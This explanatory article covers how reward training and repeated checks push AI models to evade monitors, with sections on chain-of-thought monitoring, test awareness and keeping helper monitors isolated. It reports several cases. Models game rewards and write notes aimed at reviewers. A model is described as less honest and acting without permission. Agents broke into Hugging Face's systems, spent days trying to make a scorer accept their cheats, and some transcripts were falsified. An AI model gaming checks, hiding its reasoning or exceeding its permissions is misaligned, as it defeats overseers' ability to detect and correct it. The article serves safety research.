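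Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and modified the classifier before using it there, to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Most of the training has since resumed, though some environments stayed paused until people could review them.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, propose letting the model learn from the cheats a monitor detects, but confining the resulting changes to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. Because the model loses no reward when the monitor catches it, training puts much less pressure on it to hide its cheating. Removing the parameters also prevented some cheats that the monitor could not detect. So far they have tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

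Many monitors read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. If the grader that sets the reward reads it too, training favours reasoning that looks good to the grader, and a model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders not see the chain of thought, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This would protect at least one source of evidence from direct reward pressure.

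Ordinary software errors can undo the separation. Anthropic tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, but found that several misconfigurations had caused some of its runs to train on it. Even when the grader sees only the answer, rewarding the answer strengthens whatever reasoning led to it, so some indirect pressure on the reasoning probably remains.

### Failed checks and repeated runs

A *test set* is a collection of examples that researchers keep out of training to measure how a model handles new cases. If they try many versions of a model and keep the one with the best test score, they gradually overfit to the test set, even though no version trains on it. If 20 versions would each answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, their scores on a test of 1,000 questions will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will score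 about 82.4% on average. On a fresh test, that version would score about 80% on average.

Gleave and colleagues compare this to the pressure created when developers act on a failed audit. For example, a tool that inspects a model's internal workings might find signs of deception, and developers might adjust the settings until the signs disappear. The new settings may have made the model honest, or they may produce a kind of deception the tool can't detect. Developers can expose a lucky score by using a fresh test set, but if they run the same tool again, it will usually make the same mistake.

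Gleave and colleagues expect companies to try again after a failed check, because a large model costs too much to abandon. Each new attempt is another chance to find an exploit. For example, a Go player on the research team adapted the attack on KataGo to another program, Leela Zero, after only a few games of trial and error, and then won often.

How dangerous this is depends on what the developers change between attempts. The table assumes that a check catches nine out of ten flawed models and passes every sound one, and that developers retrain until a model passes.

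| Share of attempts that really fix the problem | Average number of attempts until a model passes | Chance that the passing model is still flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 9% |
| 20% | 3.6 | 29% |
| 5% | 6.9 | 66% |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91% |

Developers are near the top of the table if they understand why a model failed and remove the cause, and near the bottom if they change settings more or less at random. In the second case, a model that passes probably has a problem that the check missed.

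During reward training of Claude Mythos Preview, the model began writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In February 2026, Anthropic tried to remove a cause of this behaviour by going back to a copy saved three days earlier and changing the environments before continuing. That is much better than trying new settings until the notes disappear, but people still had to notice the behaviour first, and a less visible exploit could have survived the rollback.

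GPT-6.1 Astra shows how a failed check can lead to another attempt. OpenAI cancelled its release in September 2026 after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The model was less honest about what it had done, and it took actions without asking for permission. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI hoped to do more reward training from the same base model. The tests worked in this case, but if OpenAI reuses them to choose later models, a good result will gradually become weaker evidence of alignment, unless it also has tests that played no part in the redesign.

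In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. These reviews give people more chances to stop a dangerous model, but they also give developers more results to tune against.

Choosing among the checkpoints of one run creates much less pressure than reward training. Suppose each checkpoint has a one-in-10,000 chance of fooling the final check. If developers save 64 checkpoints and release the one with the best result, their chance of releasing one that fools the check is at most 0.64%. By contrast, in the run that Lyu and colleagues describe, the judge gave 76,800 verdicts, and each could change the model.

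But the 0.64% limit assumes only 64 options, and automation could allow far more. If an automated researcher tried 10,000 methods, each with the same one-in-10,000 chance of fooling the check, the limit would rise to 100% and no longer be useful. In one experiment, Anthropic had its model Claude devise training methods to reduce alignment failures, and judged them using alignment evaluations. Anthropic notes that these evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that it did not test whether the gains would last through extensive reward training on other tasks.

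### A model that recognises a test

A check at the end of training gives the main system no reward for passing. Its results can still be misleading if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test, and OpenAI reports that this has already affected alignment evaluations.

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports on an OpenAI study of six models. Depending on the model, they wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions studied in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Good behaviour on that test is therefore weaker evidence about real use than it appears.

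This can become a problem even if the model has no plan to deceive. Suppose developers try two changes to a model that often exceeds its permissions. One makes it respect permissions everywhere. The other makes it better at recognising tests, and it already behaves well when it recognises one. Both changes may improve the test score equally, so the developers could easily keep the wrong one.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, and setting limits above which work may not continue. Developers can most easily count the suspicions that a model writes down, but models often leave out what influenced them. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment described by Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A change that made a model stop writing about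 tests would satisfy the limit even if the model still recognised them.

Models can also look for a helper's flaws during an evaluation. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, programs in which a model acts by itself over many steps, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and report on their total of six days of work at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt (2026) writes in his summary that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to understand how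 the scorer worked.

This was an evaluation rather than amplification training, so it did not test input control, but it weakens one reason for trusting a final check. Gleave and colleagues expected such a check to be hard to fool, partly because the main system could not learn about it by direct trial and error. A long evaluation with many agents gives the agents time for trial and error before the check ends.

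The incident also affected the evidence that other helpers would use. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were falsified. A monitor that relies on transcripts can be wrong about the falsified ones even if its judgement is sound. OpenAI's guidelines now recommend storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them.

### How far developers can keep helpers apart

Gleave and colleagues recommend separating the main system from its helpers as far as possible. If a helper is not needed to supply the training signal, the main system should not be able to query it. Any contact between the two should take place in an isolated environment, and developers should not train on the results.

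When a check becomes part of training, a model may learn to pass it without gaining the quality it was meant to test. For example, developers sometimes train image classifiers on slightly altered pictures to make them harder to fool. Some of these classifiers then resist the usual attacks but still fail on altered pictures made to fool a different model, so they have learned to pass the test more than to recognise images reliably. Similarly, if developers reward a model for internal workings that an inspection tool rates as human-like, the model may develop workings that get a good rating while something the tool can't detect determines its answers.

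A check is useful only if it can stop a release, so developers have to act on its results even if they keep them out of training. They could keep one check for the final decision and use others while they are still changing the model. If the model fails the final check and they use details of the failure to repair it, they need a new final check for the next attempt.

Isolation can only be partial when the helper supplies the training signal, because the main system and the helper must exchange answers and scores. Developers can hide a judge's parameters and instructions, but the main system gradually learns from the scores what the judge accepts. Imitative amplification allows even less isolation, because the helper consists of copies of the main system. Gleave and colleagues therefore suggest avoiding optimisation pressure on these helpers, which is the purpose of input control.

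They also suggest using several independent helpers of different kinds, so that at least one is likely to raise the alarm. As with voting among copies, this helps less if the helpers share flaws, and a search that keeps whatever passes will tend to find those flaws. An answer can also combine exploits, with one passage that misleads the first helper and another that misleads the second.

More helpers also raise more false alarms. If each of three helpers wrongly flags 5% of sound models, the three together will flag about 14%. Developers may then get used to dismissing warnings, as Anthropic's reviewers did.

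The order in which helpers work also matters. OpenAI monitors training runs with simple detectors that read the model's internal activity at every step. When the detectors find something suspicious, they pass it to more capable automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. The two kinds of monitor use different evidence, which should make their errors less alike. But the investigators see only what the detectors pass on, so they can correct false alarms more easily than missed exploits. To catch missed exploits, they would also need to examine some unflagged cases.

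It can be hard to arrange for a monitor to be independent of the model it checks. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to flag 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule, and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought, according to Exame. The institute pointed to the risk that models from one family share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning, which the institute said made its evaluations less effective. The published account does not give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse with the full reasoning, so shared blind spots are only one possible reason.

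Measuring how much pressure each part of the process adds would help developers decide which helpers to separate. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to calculate which pressures make a given trait more common during reward training. Measuring the effect of choices between runs would also require records of the rejected models, because developers can't tell what a choice removed from the models they kept alone.
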